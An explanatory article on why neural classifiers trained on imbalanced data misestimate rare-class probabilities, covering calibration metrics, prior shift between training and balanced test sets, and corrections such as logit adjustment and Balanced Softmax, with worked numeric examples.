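# Neural classifiers' under-confidence on rare classes, and calibration regularisation as a remedy

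## What are confidence, calibration and class imbalance?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, card payments or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. For each input it computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest. In many real datasets, most of the examples belong to a few classes, and the other classes have very few. Networks trained on such data recognise the rare classes poorly and often give them inaccurate probabilities. Researchers usually describe these networks as under-confident about rare classes, meaning that the probabilities are too low. As a remedy, they have proposed calibration regularisers, which are changes to the training procedure intended to bring the predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies. Some studies, however, find networks over-confident on the same classes.

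### From features to probabilities

The layers of a network turn an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector $x$. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and usually a constant $b_k$, the bias. Multiplying the features by the weights entry by entry and adding up the products gives a raw score for the class, its logit:

$$z_k = w_k^\top x + b_k$$

A logit can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

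$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the logits raises the first class's probability from 0.67 to 0.87 but keeps the classes in the same order. A network's confidence can therefore rise substantially without any improvement in its accuracy.

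The softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive. An alternative, the sigmoid, scores each class separately, but *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes the softmax with cross-entropy as by far the most common choice for image recognition.

Cross-entropy is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one example whose true class is $y$ it is

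$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)$$

With the three logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class $k$. Each training step therefore pushes up the true class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and pushes down every other logit in proportion to $p_k$.

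Labels are normally one-hot, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for each of the others. On a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss reaches zero only at $p_y = 1$, which the softmax produces only if the true class's logit exceeds the rest by an infinite margin. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) makes this central to its explanation of over-confidence. In principle, minimising the loss should not make a network over-confident, because cross-entropy averaged over the true distribution of the data is smallest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result recalled in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). But a real network learns from a finite sample with a single label per example, and a large network can fit those labels almost perfectly.

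### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts, which is the largest of the $p_k$. A class probability is the probability it gives to a particular class, whether or not it predicts that class. If a network gives a skin photograph a probability of 0.90 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for melanoma, its confidence is 0.90 and its class probability for melanoma is 0.10. A network rarely predicts classes that were rare in its training data, so a study of confidence alone may provide little information about the probabilities it gives to those classes.

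Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting. When a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of those days. A survey, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 forecasts into ten groups by their stated probability and gave the percentage of times it rained for each group. Researchers now check classifiers in much the same way. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days is over-confident about rain if it rains on only 60 of them, and under-confident if it rains on 95.

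For a classifier's predictions, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. The same condition for a named class $k$ reads

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = p) = p$$

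If a network gives each of 1,000 scans a probability of 0.05 for some disease, about 50 of those patients should have it. If 100 do, the network is under-confident about the disease. Class-wise calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in this way for every class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes this as stricter than calibration over all classes together, because an estimate that is too high for one class can no longer cancel one that is too low for another. Several metrics summarise calibration as a single number, most commonly the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

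Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one, because a patient either has the disease or does not, and a predicted probability of 0.7 will be off by 0.3 or 0.7. Calibrated probabilities can also be useless. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero. Similarly, if one patient in 100 has a disease, a network that outputs 0.01 for every scan is perfectly calibrated for that disease but cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones. Calibration also depends on the population. If the same network were used in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, its output of 0.01 would be ten times too low.

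### Over-confidence in modern networks

Around 2005, neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network designed in the 1990s had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet from 2016 was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

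Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further only by becoming more confident in those answers. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the cross-entropy, so its accuracy improved but its probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The researchers did not claim to have shown that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

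Later work has qualified this finding. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that the newest image classifiers, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that three later architectures are under-confident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, though they name architecture, large-scale pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration did not appear in the four medical image collections they also tested. It therefore seems that training on one-hot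 labels commonly produces over-confidence, but that other parts of the training recipe can outweigh this effect.

### Class imbalance and why it matters

A dataset has class imbalance when its classes differ widely in their number of training examples. Cui and colleagues define the imbalance factor as the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. It is 1.78 for the standard ImageNet training set and 500 for the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of about 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species. Because the factor depends only on the largest and smallest classes, it does not show how many classes are rare. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) built two types of dataset with the same factor, one where class sizes shrink gradually and one where half the classes share one large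 size and the other half share one small size.

A class's prior is its share of a population or dataset. A class with 5 of 10,000 training examples has a training prior of 0.05%. A class with a low prior can still have many examples, as when a type of fraud makes up one payment in a thousand but supplies 50,000 examples. A class with only five examples is also rare in absolute terms, and a network can memorise them. A prior shift is a difference between the class priors in the training data and those in the data on which the network is used or tested.

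Errors in the predicted probability of a rare class do the most harm when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose that checking a card payment costs a bank 5 euros and that a fraud it fails to check costs 500. A check is then worth making whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 1%. If 2% of the payments in a group are fraudulent but a network gives each one a fraud probability of 0.5%, the bank lets them all through and loses an average of 10 euros per payment, twice the price of a check. The network's confidence that these payments are legitimate is 99.5% when it should be 98%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points that would have little effect on an average over all predictions. But the fraud probability, which determines the bank's decision, is too low by a factor of four. Overestimating the probability of fraud would instead lead the bank to check many legitimate payments unnecessarily.

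The same applies to medical screening, where a doctor may want a further test at a 3% chance of cancer, long before cancer becomes the most likely diagnosis. Lane makes this case for safety-critical uses in general, where the right action can depend on unlikely but severe outcomes. Hekler and colleagues suggest that under-confidence may be an advantage in medicine, since cautious predictions are often preferable. That is reasonable for confidence in the predicted class, but not for the probability of a rare disease, where an estimate that is too low can mean a missed case. Calibration matters less if only the order of cases counts, as when a clinic re-examines the 100 highest-scoring scans whatever their scores. A clinic with enough cases of its own can also adjust its threshold to compensate for a known distortion.

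### The long-tailed test beds

Most experiments on the subject use long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. These are usually made by removing images from balanced datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among 10 and 100 classes. Cui and colleagues made CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT by deleting training images so that class sizes fall exponentially from one class to the next, with imbalance factors from 10 to 200. At a factor of 100, CIFAR-100-LT has roughly 10,800 training images, with 500 in its most common class and 5 in its rarest.

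*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a larger dataset of about 115,800 photographs sampled from ImageNet in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, so the imbalance factor is 256. The paper also introduced the custom of reporting accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20.

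In all these datasets the training set is imbalanced and the test set is not. Cui and colleagues left the CIFAR test images as they were, at 1,000 per class for CIFAR-10 and 100 per class for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-LT test set has 50 images of every class, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), which also lists the exact size of each training group. Set against the balanced test set, those counts give the following shares:

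| Training images per class | Classes | Training images | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 391 | 89,293 | 77.1% | 39.1% |
| 20 to 100 | 473 | 24,910 | 21.5% | 47.3% |
| Fewer than 20 | 136 | 1,643 | 1.4% | 13.6% |

*LIFT+* (2025), a method for adapting pretrained models to long-tailed data, still follows the convention of class-balanced testing on four datasets. One good reason for the convention is that if the test set had the same class frequencies as the training set, a network could ignore the 136 rarest classes of ImageNet-LT and lose little more than one point of accuracy. Cao and colleagues add that rare classes matter in many applications for reasons such as fairness or transfer to new domains.

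The convention of training on imbalanced data and testing on balanced data builds a prior shift into calibration experiments. The rarest class of ImageNet-LT makes up about one in 23,000 training images but one in 1,000 test images. A network whose probabilities were exactly right for a population with the training priors would therefore be miscalibrated on the test set, and the test result alone would not be enough to tell why.

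Networks trained on these datasets are also over-confident, and more so than networks trained on balanced data. Zhong and colleagues trained the same 32-layer network on the balanced CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. The network trained on CIFAR-100-LT had the higher ECE, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, a 50-layer network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had an accuracy of 45.7% and an ECE of 13.7%. Both results pool predictions for common and rare classes, so they do not show how the excess confidence is spread across classes.

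## When is a classifier under-confident about a rare class?

Studies disagree about whether classifiers are under-confident or over-confident on rare classes partly because researchers use "under-confident on a rare class" for four different claims:

- Cases that truly belong to the rare class receive low probabilities for it.
- Among cases that receive the same probability for the rare class, the class occurs more often than that probability implies.
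- When the classifier predicts the rare class, it is right more often than its confidence implies.
- The classifier's probabilities for the rare class are too low for a test population in which every class is equally common.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give low probabilities to true members of a class, because calibration concerns all the cases that share a given probability, not just the true members. Low probabilities for true members are therefore not in themselves a calibration error, while the other three claims all describe one.

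### How true members score low without any error

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and the only useful information about each patient is the result of a blood test. The test flags 160 patients, 80 of whom have the disease. Of the 840 patients it does not flag, 20 have the disease. The correct disease probability is 80/160 = 0.50 for a flagged patient and 20/840 = 0.024 for an unflagged one. A classifier that outputs these two probabilities is perfectly calibrated.

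Sorting the same patients by their true state makes the classifier seem to underestimate the disease badly, even though any increase in its disease probabilities would make them wrong. Of the 100 sick patients, 80 receive a disease probability of 0.50 and 20 receive 0.024, an average of 0.40. The 900 healthy patients receive an average probability of 0.93 for being healthy.

The asymmetry comes from the class sizes. The classifier's disease probabilities add up to 100, which is the true number of sick patients. The sick patients receive only 40.5 of that total, so they fall 59.5 short, and the missing 59.5 goes to the healthy patients. Spread over 100 sick patients, this is a shortfall of 0.60 each. Spread over 900 healthy ones, it is an excess of 0.07 each. In general, let $\pi$ be the share of the class in the population, $m_1$ the average class probability among its members and $m_0$ the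 average among everyone else. If the classifier's average probability for the class equals $\pi$, then

$$\pi\,(1 - m_1) = (1 - \pi)\,m_0$$

The members' shortfall is therefore $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the error on the other cases. That ratio is 9 for a class that makes up 10% of the population and 99 for one that makes up 1%.

For a calibrated classifier, it is also possible to say what determines $m_1$. Among cases with probability $p$, a fraction $p$ are members, so cases with high probabilities count for more in the members' average:

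$$m_1 = \frac{E[p^2]}{\pi} = \pi + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\pi}$$

The average rises only if the probabilities spread further apart, and it reaches 1 only if every probability is 0 or 1. A better blood test that flagged 100 patients, 80 of them sick, would raise $m_1$ from 0.40 to 0.64 without changing calibration. Scaling up the old probabilities would also raise $m_1$, but it would worsen calibration. Low probabilities for true members can be a serious problem for a clinic, but the remedy is better information or a lower decision threshold.

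### Studies that sort cases by true class

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, reported that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of rare-class cases, even when overall calibration looks good. To correct this, they calibrated several models on balanced random samples of the data and averaged the results, which greatly improved the scores of rare-class cases and had little effect on overall calibration.

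To measure the problem, they proposed a stratified version of the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of a class and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the case belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. The stratified version has one score for members of the class and one for all other cases:

$$\alpha = E[(1-p)^2 \mid \text{member}], \qquad \beta = E[p^2 \mid \text{not a member}]$$

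*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as counterparts of recall and specificity, the shares of members and non-members that a classifier labels correctly. Like recall, $\alpha$ is computed only over true members of the class. In the blood-test example, $\alpha$ is 0.39 and $\beta$ is 0.023, so the error on sick patients is 17 times as large as the error on healthy patients, even though every probability is correct.

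Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) make this objection to Wallace and Dahabreh directly in *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees*. They argue that the 2012 conclusion is based largely on rare-class cases receiving small probabilities, which may be the correct probabilities for those cases. In one of their simulations, the average probability of the rare event was 0.0022, and none of a million cases had a probability above 0.06. Even a model that gave the exact probabilities would assign every rare event 0.06 or less. For the same reason, they dismiss studies in which a classifier "ignores" a rare class because it never predicts it. If the true probability never exceeds 0.5, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is correct never to predict the class, and the problem is the threshold.

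Wallace and Dahabreh also offered a theoretical reason, a known bias in logistic regression, which is a classifier with a single layer of weights and a sigmoid output. In a special case, the bias in the estimated constant term is approximately

$$\frac{\pi - 0.5}{n\,\pi\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. The result is negative for a rare class, so the bias does lower its probabilities, but the effect is small. With 500 cases, 2% of them rare, Phelps and colleagues calculate a bias of $-0.049$ on the log-odds scale, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.488. A probability of 0.02 would become 0.019. That is a relative error of about 5% from a dataset with only ten rare cases, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The formula covers only logistic regression, and it does not describe a large network that can memorise its few rare examples.

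As the objection shows, low probabilities for true members are not evidence of bias. But Wallace and Dahabreh's classifiers may still have been miscalibrated on the rare class, since "good overall calibration" could hide an error there.

Other studies have drawn similar conclusions from data sorted by true class. *Deep Neural Networks for Behavioral Credit Rating* (2020) examined a boosted decision tree model on loans with a default rate of 4.91%. The median default probability was 4.4% for loans that defaulted and 0.05% for those that did not. The paper called the model's behaviour on defaulted loans undesirable because most of them had probabilities near zero. However, their median probability was still much higher than that of the other loans, and the medians do not show whether 4% of the loans given a 4% probability of default did default.

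A calibrated classifier can have a much higher Brier score on a rare class than on a common one. *Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* (2022) compared six risk models by the true state of each patient. Their Brier scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 for women in the normal state and between 0.70 and 0.86 for those in the high-grade state, and the researchers concluded that the models were strongly biased towards the normal state. But if 2% of a population had the high-grade state, a calibrated model that gave every woman a 0.02 probability of having it would score 0.96 on the high-grade cases and 0.0004 on the others, which is a larger gap with no miscalibration.

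Squared error depends on both calibration and how predictable the outcome is. According to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026), perfect predictions have an expected Brier score of 0.25 when every true probability is one half, while slightly inaccurate predictions on data with more varied probabilities can score 0.17. Still, Lane describes the stratified Brier score as a measure of class-specific calibration.

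A classifier's $\alpha$ can improve while its probabilities get worse. If the blood-test classifier gave flagged patients a probability of 0.80 and all others 0.10, its $\alpha$ would fall from 0.39 to 0.19, which looks like a large improvement for the sick patients. But only half of the patients given 0.80 would be sick, and the Brier score over all patients would worsen from 0.060 to 0.079. A classifier that gave every patient a probability of 1 would have a perfect $\alpha$ of zero.

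Collell, Prelec and Patil (2018), in *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, found this effect in practice. They trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are averaged, on two-class datasets with a rare class. Ensembles trained on rebalanced data had lower Brier scores on the rare class than those trained on the natural class shares. But calibration plots, which compare the predicted probability of the rare class with its observed frequency, showed that the rebalanced ensembles tended to overestimate that frequency. The ensembles trained on natural shares looked well calibrated on 21 of 36 datasets with decision trees and 15 of 26 with neural networks, though these counts are approximate because the researchers judged the plots by eye. The rare-class Brier score and the calibration plots can therefore favour different methods.

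### Studies that sort cases by stated probability

Plots of this kind are called reliability diagrams. A calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and a point below it means that the class occurs less often than the classifier predicts. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tool for drawing and exploring these diagrams, reports a test of how class imbalance affects a small neural network. The test used artificial data with 10 classes and 20 features, 10 of which were noise. In one dataset the classes were equally common. In the other two, a single class made up 50% or 90% of the cases, and the other nine were equally common. Each class had its own diagram, which treated all the others as "not this class".

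The most common class was well calibrated in all three datasets. As the imbalance grew, the diagrams of the rare classes moved below the diagonal, so the network became over-confident about them. Prior shift cannot explain this result, because Xenopoulos and colleagues split the data at random into equal halves for training and testing, which gave both halves about the same class shares. The evidence is limited to one type of network on synthetic data, and the researchers did not report the size of the pattern they saw in the diagrams. Each rare class also made up only about 1.1% of the most imbalanced dataset. With the 10,000 cases used in a companion experiment, that would mean about 55 training examples per rare class, and few test cases with a high probability for any of them.

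Over-prediction of rare classes also appears in decision trees, which divide cases into groups by applying one threshold on one feature at a time. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, simulated data with known true probabilities. They trained each tree on a million cases until every group contained only one class, then compared its average rare-class probability on a million new cases with the true average:

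| Share of rare class | Average predicted probability divided by true average |
|---|---|
| 49.8% | 1.001 |
| 16.0% | 1.106 |
| 6.1% | 1.188 |
| 2.1% | 1.233 |
| 0.2% | 1.157 |

When the rare class made up 2.1% of cases, the trees overestimated its probability by 23% on average. The size of the overestimate depended on the data, and it never exceeded 4% with normally distributed features. This average shows that the probabilities were too high overall. An average error of zero would not have proved that the trees were calibrated, though, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

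In their 2025 paper, Phelps and colleagues explained part of this bias mathematically, using a dataset with a single rare case. A tree of this kind gives each new case a probability of 0 or 1, so its estimate of how common the class is equals the size of the region it assigns to the class. With ten cases placed uniformly at random along one feature, the tree draws its boundaries halfway between the rare case and its neighbours. The rare case lies between two others with probability 0.8, and its region then covers 1/11 of the range on average. It lies at either end with probability 0.2, and its region then extends to the edge and covers 1.5/11 on average. The overall average is exactly 1/10, the true share.

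The bias appears when there are several features. If the rare case has the highest or lowest value on any of them, the tree will use that feature, because a single split then isolates the case. The larger regions therefore occur more often than they would by chance. In simulations with two features, the trees overestimated the rare class's share by 17.6% with ten cases and by 7.5% with 50.

Neural networks do not build regions in this way, and Phelps and colleagues leave open whether other learning methods share the bias. Even tree-based models do not always show it. When the researchers forecast wildfires in Alberta with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, some versions predicted far fewer fires than occurred. The researchers had trained these forests on data with most of the no-fire cases removed and then corrected the probabilities for the removal, so the result does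 not isolate the effect of imbalance.

### Confidence in predictions of the rare class

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe networks trained on imbalanced data as over-confident in common classes and under-confident in rare ones. Their aim is to estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled images from its average confidence, so they need confidence and accuracy to match. For each class $j$, they take the $N_j$ cases that the network predicts as $j$ and compute the gap

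$$d_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\ \hat{y}_i = j} q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\ \hat{y}_i = j} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $q_i$ is the confidence in case $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ and $y_i$ are its predicted and true classes. A negative gap means that predictions of the class are right more often than their confidence implies. Li and colleagues' explanation is that such networks often mistake rare-class images for common ones but seldom do the reverse. The few predictions of a rare class are therefore mostly right.

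This gap covers only the cases in which the rare class has the highest probability, so it can have the opposite sign to the error over all cases. Suppose a network gives a rare class a probability of 0.04 in 900 cases, 18 of which belong to it. In another 20 cases it predicts the class with a confidence of 0.60, and 15 of these predictions are right. These predictions are under-confident, because 75% are right at a stated confidence of 60%. But the probabilities for the class add up to 48 over all 920 cases, and only 33 cases belong to it, so the network overestimates the class by 45% overall. A single network could therefore show both Li and colleagues' finding and the rare-class curves of Xenopoulos and colleagues.

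Li and colleagues illustrate their claim on CIFAR-10-LT after temperature scaling, a post-hoc recalibration method that divides all logits by one number, chosen so that average confidence equals average accuracy on held-out images. Once the two averages are equal, over-confidence in predictions of some classes must be balanced by under-confidence in predictions of others. Suppose a network is initially over-confident by 15 percentage points when it predicts common classes and by 5 points when it predicts rare ones. Lowering its confidence by about 10 points throughout would make it under-confident when it predicts rare classes. The illustration therefore shows that calibration differs between classes, but not whether the original network was under-confident about the rare ones.

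### The same classifier on a balanced test set

Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100 and, as is usual, tested on balanced images. The resulting prior shift alone could produce the pattern they describe. In the blood-test example, the test flags 80% of sick patients and 8.9% of healthy ones. If it behaves in the same way on a population of 900 sick and 900 healthy patients, it flags 720 sick and 80 healthy patients. The classifier's probabilities are now far too low:

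| Patients | Disease probability from the classifier | Share with the disease when 1 in 10 is sick | Share with the disease when half are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Not flagged | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.18 |

On the balanced population, the classifier is under-confident about the disease in both groups. It is also over-confident about health, giving unflagged patients a 97.6% probability of being healthy when only 82% are. This matches the pattern of over-confidence in common classes and under-confidence in rare ones, even though the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the population it learned from. The overall over-confidence that Zhong and colleagues measured on balanced test sets may have a similar cause, because networks trained on long-tailed data mostly predict common classes.

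Balancing the test set can make an over-confident classifier look under-confident. A network that gave flagged patients a disease probability of 0.70 would be over-confident on the original population, where 50% of them are sick, but under-confident on the balanced population, where 90% are. Xenopoulos and colleagues tested on data with the same class shares as their training data and found over-confidence, whereas Li and colleagues tested on balanced data and found under-confidence, so the two results do not contradict each other.

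The stratified Brier score cannot detect this kind of error. Prati and Johari prove that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same when the class shares change, as long as the classifier's scores within each class do not. In the blood-test example they are 0.39 and 0.023 in both populations, although the classifier is perfectly calibrated in one and its scores for flagged patients are 40 percentage points too low in the other.

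Adjusting each class separately does not fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues also tested their method on images from only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10-LT. The estimated accuracy was wrong by an average of 27.0 percentage points without class-specific adjustments and 21.7 with them.

Whether to correct the probabilities for a balanced population depends on where the classifier will be used. If the clinic's patients resemble the original 1,000, raising the probability for flagged patients from 0.50 to 0.90 would improve the result on a balanced test set, but doctors would then expect 144 of the 160 flagged patients to be sick when only 80 are.

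## How do class frequencies in the training data enter the predicted probabilities?

The blood-test classifier became under-confident when sick patients rose from a tenth to half of the population, although neither the classifier nor the test had changed. Bayes' rule explains this by splitting the probability of a class into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on how common the class is.

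### The prior inside the logit

For an input $x$ and a class $k$ with prior $\pi_k$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid k)\,\pi_k}{P(x)}$$

The likelihood $P(x \mid k)$ measures how often members of class $k$ look like $x$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(k \mid x) = \log P(x \mid k) + \log \pi_k - \log P(x)$$

The last term is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores any number added to all the logits. Up to such a constant, a network gives exactly the right probabilities when its logits are

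$$z_k = \log P(x \mid k) + \log \pi_k$$

The prior adds a fixed amount to a class's logit, whatever the input. In CIFAR-100-LT with 500 images in the most common class and 5 in the rarest, the amounts for these two classes differ by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. An image has to be 100 times as likely under the rarest class as under the most common one before the two classes get equal probabilities.

A class that is rare in the training data gets a lower predicted probability, which is correct if the class is equally rare in the population the classifier is used on. For example, suppose a blood test flags 80% of sick patients and 8.9% of healthy ones, so a flag is about nine times as likely in a sick patient. If healthy patients outnumber sick ones by nine to one, the two factors cancel, and a flagged patient has a 0.50 probability of disease.

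### Average probabilities on the training set

Training could in principle push a rare class's probability below this correct value. On the training data itself, however, a fully fitted network cannot do so on average. The bias $b_k$ adds directly to the logit of class $k$ for every example. The slope of the total cross-entropy loss with respect to $b_k$ is therefore the sum of the logit slopes, which are $p_k - 1$ for the $N_k$ members of the class and $p_k$ for everything else:

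$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{nk} - N_k$$

At a stationary point, where every slope is zero, this becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{nk} = \frac{N_k}{N}$$

The average predicted probability of each class over the training set equals the class's share of that set. If the average were lower, the slope of the loss with respect to the class's bias would be negative, and gradient descent would still be raising the bias. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the same gradient for the classifier's weights, and the bias is simply the weight on a feature that always equals 1. The result holds for any number of layers and any imbalance factor, provided that each class has its own unpenalised bias.

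The condition that a class's average predicted probability equal its frequency in the training data doesn't determine the probability for each example. If a class has 5 of 10,000 training examples, its predicted probabilities must add up to 5 across the training set. The network can meet this condition by giving each of the five a probability of 1 and every other example 0, or by giving each of the five 0.2 and spreading the remaining 4 over the other 9,995 examples. The condition also doesn't constrain predictions on new examples, which the network may represent differently from the five it has memorised.

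Imbalance alone therefore cannot make a fitted network under-predict a rare class on its training data. Under-prediction requires a change in the population, the way the network handles unseen examples, the loss, or the point at which training stops.

### Prior shift and the odds correction

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, study the case in which the class priors change but the inputs within each class do not. The likelihoods then stay the same, and only the prior term needs replacing. With $\pi_k$ for the training prior and $\pi'_k$ for the prior in the new population,

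$$P'(k \mid x) \propto P(k \mid x)\,\frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}$$

where the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. With two classes the correction is easiest to see in odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability of the other:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the clinic where one patient in ten is sick, the prior odds of disease are 1:9. In the balanced population they are 1:1, so the correction multiplies the disease odds by 9. A flagged patient's odds rise from 1 to 9, and the probability of disease from 0.50 to 0.90. An unflagged patient's odds rise from 0.024 to 0.22, and the probability from 0.024 to 0.18. The corrected probabilities equal the frequencies of disease among flagged and unflagged patients in the balanced population.

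The correction can also lower the predicted probability. If only one patient in 20 were sick, the factor would be 0.47 and the correct probability for a flagged patient would be 0.32. The classifier would still give 0.50, so it would be over-confident about the rare disease.

Changing the decision threshold gives the same classifications as correcting the probabilities. The corrected odds of a rare class exceed 1 exactly when its original probability exceeds its training prior, which is its share of the training data, so the best threshold on a balanced population is that prior. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested this on TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that classifies new rows by comparing them with labelled example rows, without changing its weights. They used 11 two-class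 datasets, always with equal numbers from each class in the test set. The probabilities were well calibrated when the example rows were also balanced, and shifted further towards the common class as the examples became more imbalanced.

McDowell and colleagues' test builds in a prior shift, so even a network with exactly right probabilities for its example rows would show the tilt towards the common class that they describe as a bias of the network. With the rare class at 5% to 30% of the examples, moving the threshold from 0.5 to the prior raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 0.710 to 0.793, and accuracy on whichever class did worse from 0.446 to 0.729. On one dataset, numerai28.6, the average stayed at about 0.50 because the network could hardly distinguish the classes at any threshold.

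Tian and colleagues prove that predicting the class with the highest corrected probability is optimal, but only if the original probabilities are exact. For real networks they raise the factor $\pi'_k/\pi_k$ to a power $\lambda$, chosen on validation data, because full correction can overshoot. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, full correction produces too many false detections of small classes. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ in the blood-test example would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9 and give flagged patients a probability of 0.75.

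### Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax

Most long-tailed benchmarks have balanced test sets, so the new prior is the same for every class and drops out. What remains is to subtract the log of the training prior from each logit. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, call this logit adjustment and offer two versions. The post-hoc version trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy and then predicts the class with the largest

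$$z_k - \tau \log \pi_k$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength and $\tau = 1$ is the exact correction. The training-time version adds the offset inside the loss and leaves it out at prediction:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y + \tau \log \pi_y)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j + \tau \log \pi_j)}$$

The offset supplies the prior during training, so the network's own logits only have to account for the rest. The two versions should give the same predictions in a model with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, but a deep network can reach different solutions.

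Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, reached the same loss independently. Their Balanced Softmax multiplies each exponential by the number of training examples $n_k$:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_k \exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j} n_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Replacing the share $\pi_k$ with the count $n_k$ adds the same constant to every logit, so using counts is equivalent to logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$. Ren and colleagues also derived a version from a bound on the test error that uses $n_k^{1/4}$ instead of $n_k$, but the full count worked best in their experiments.

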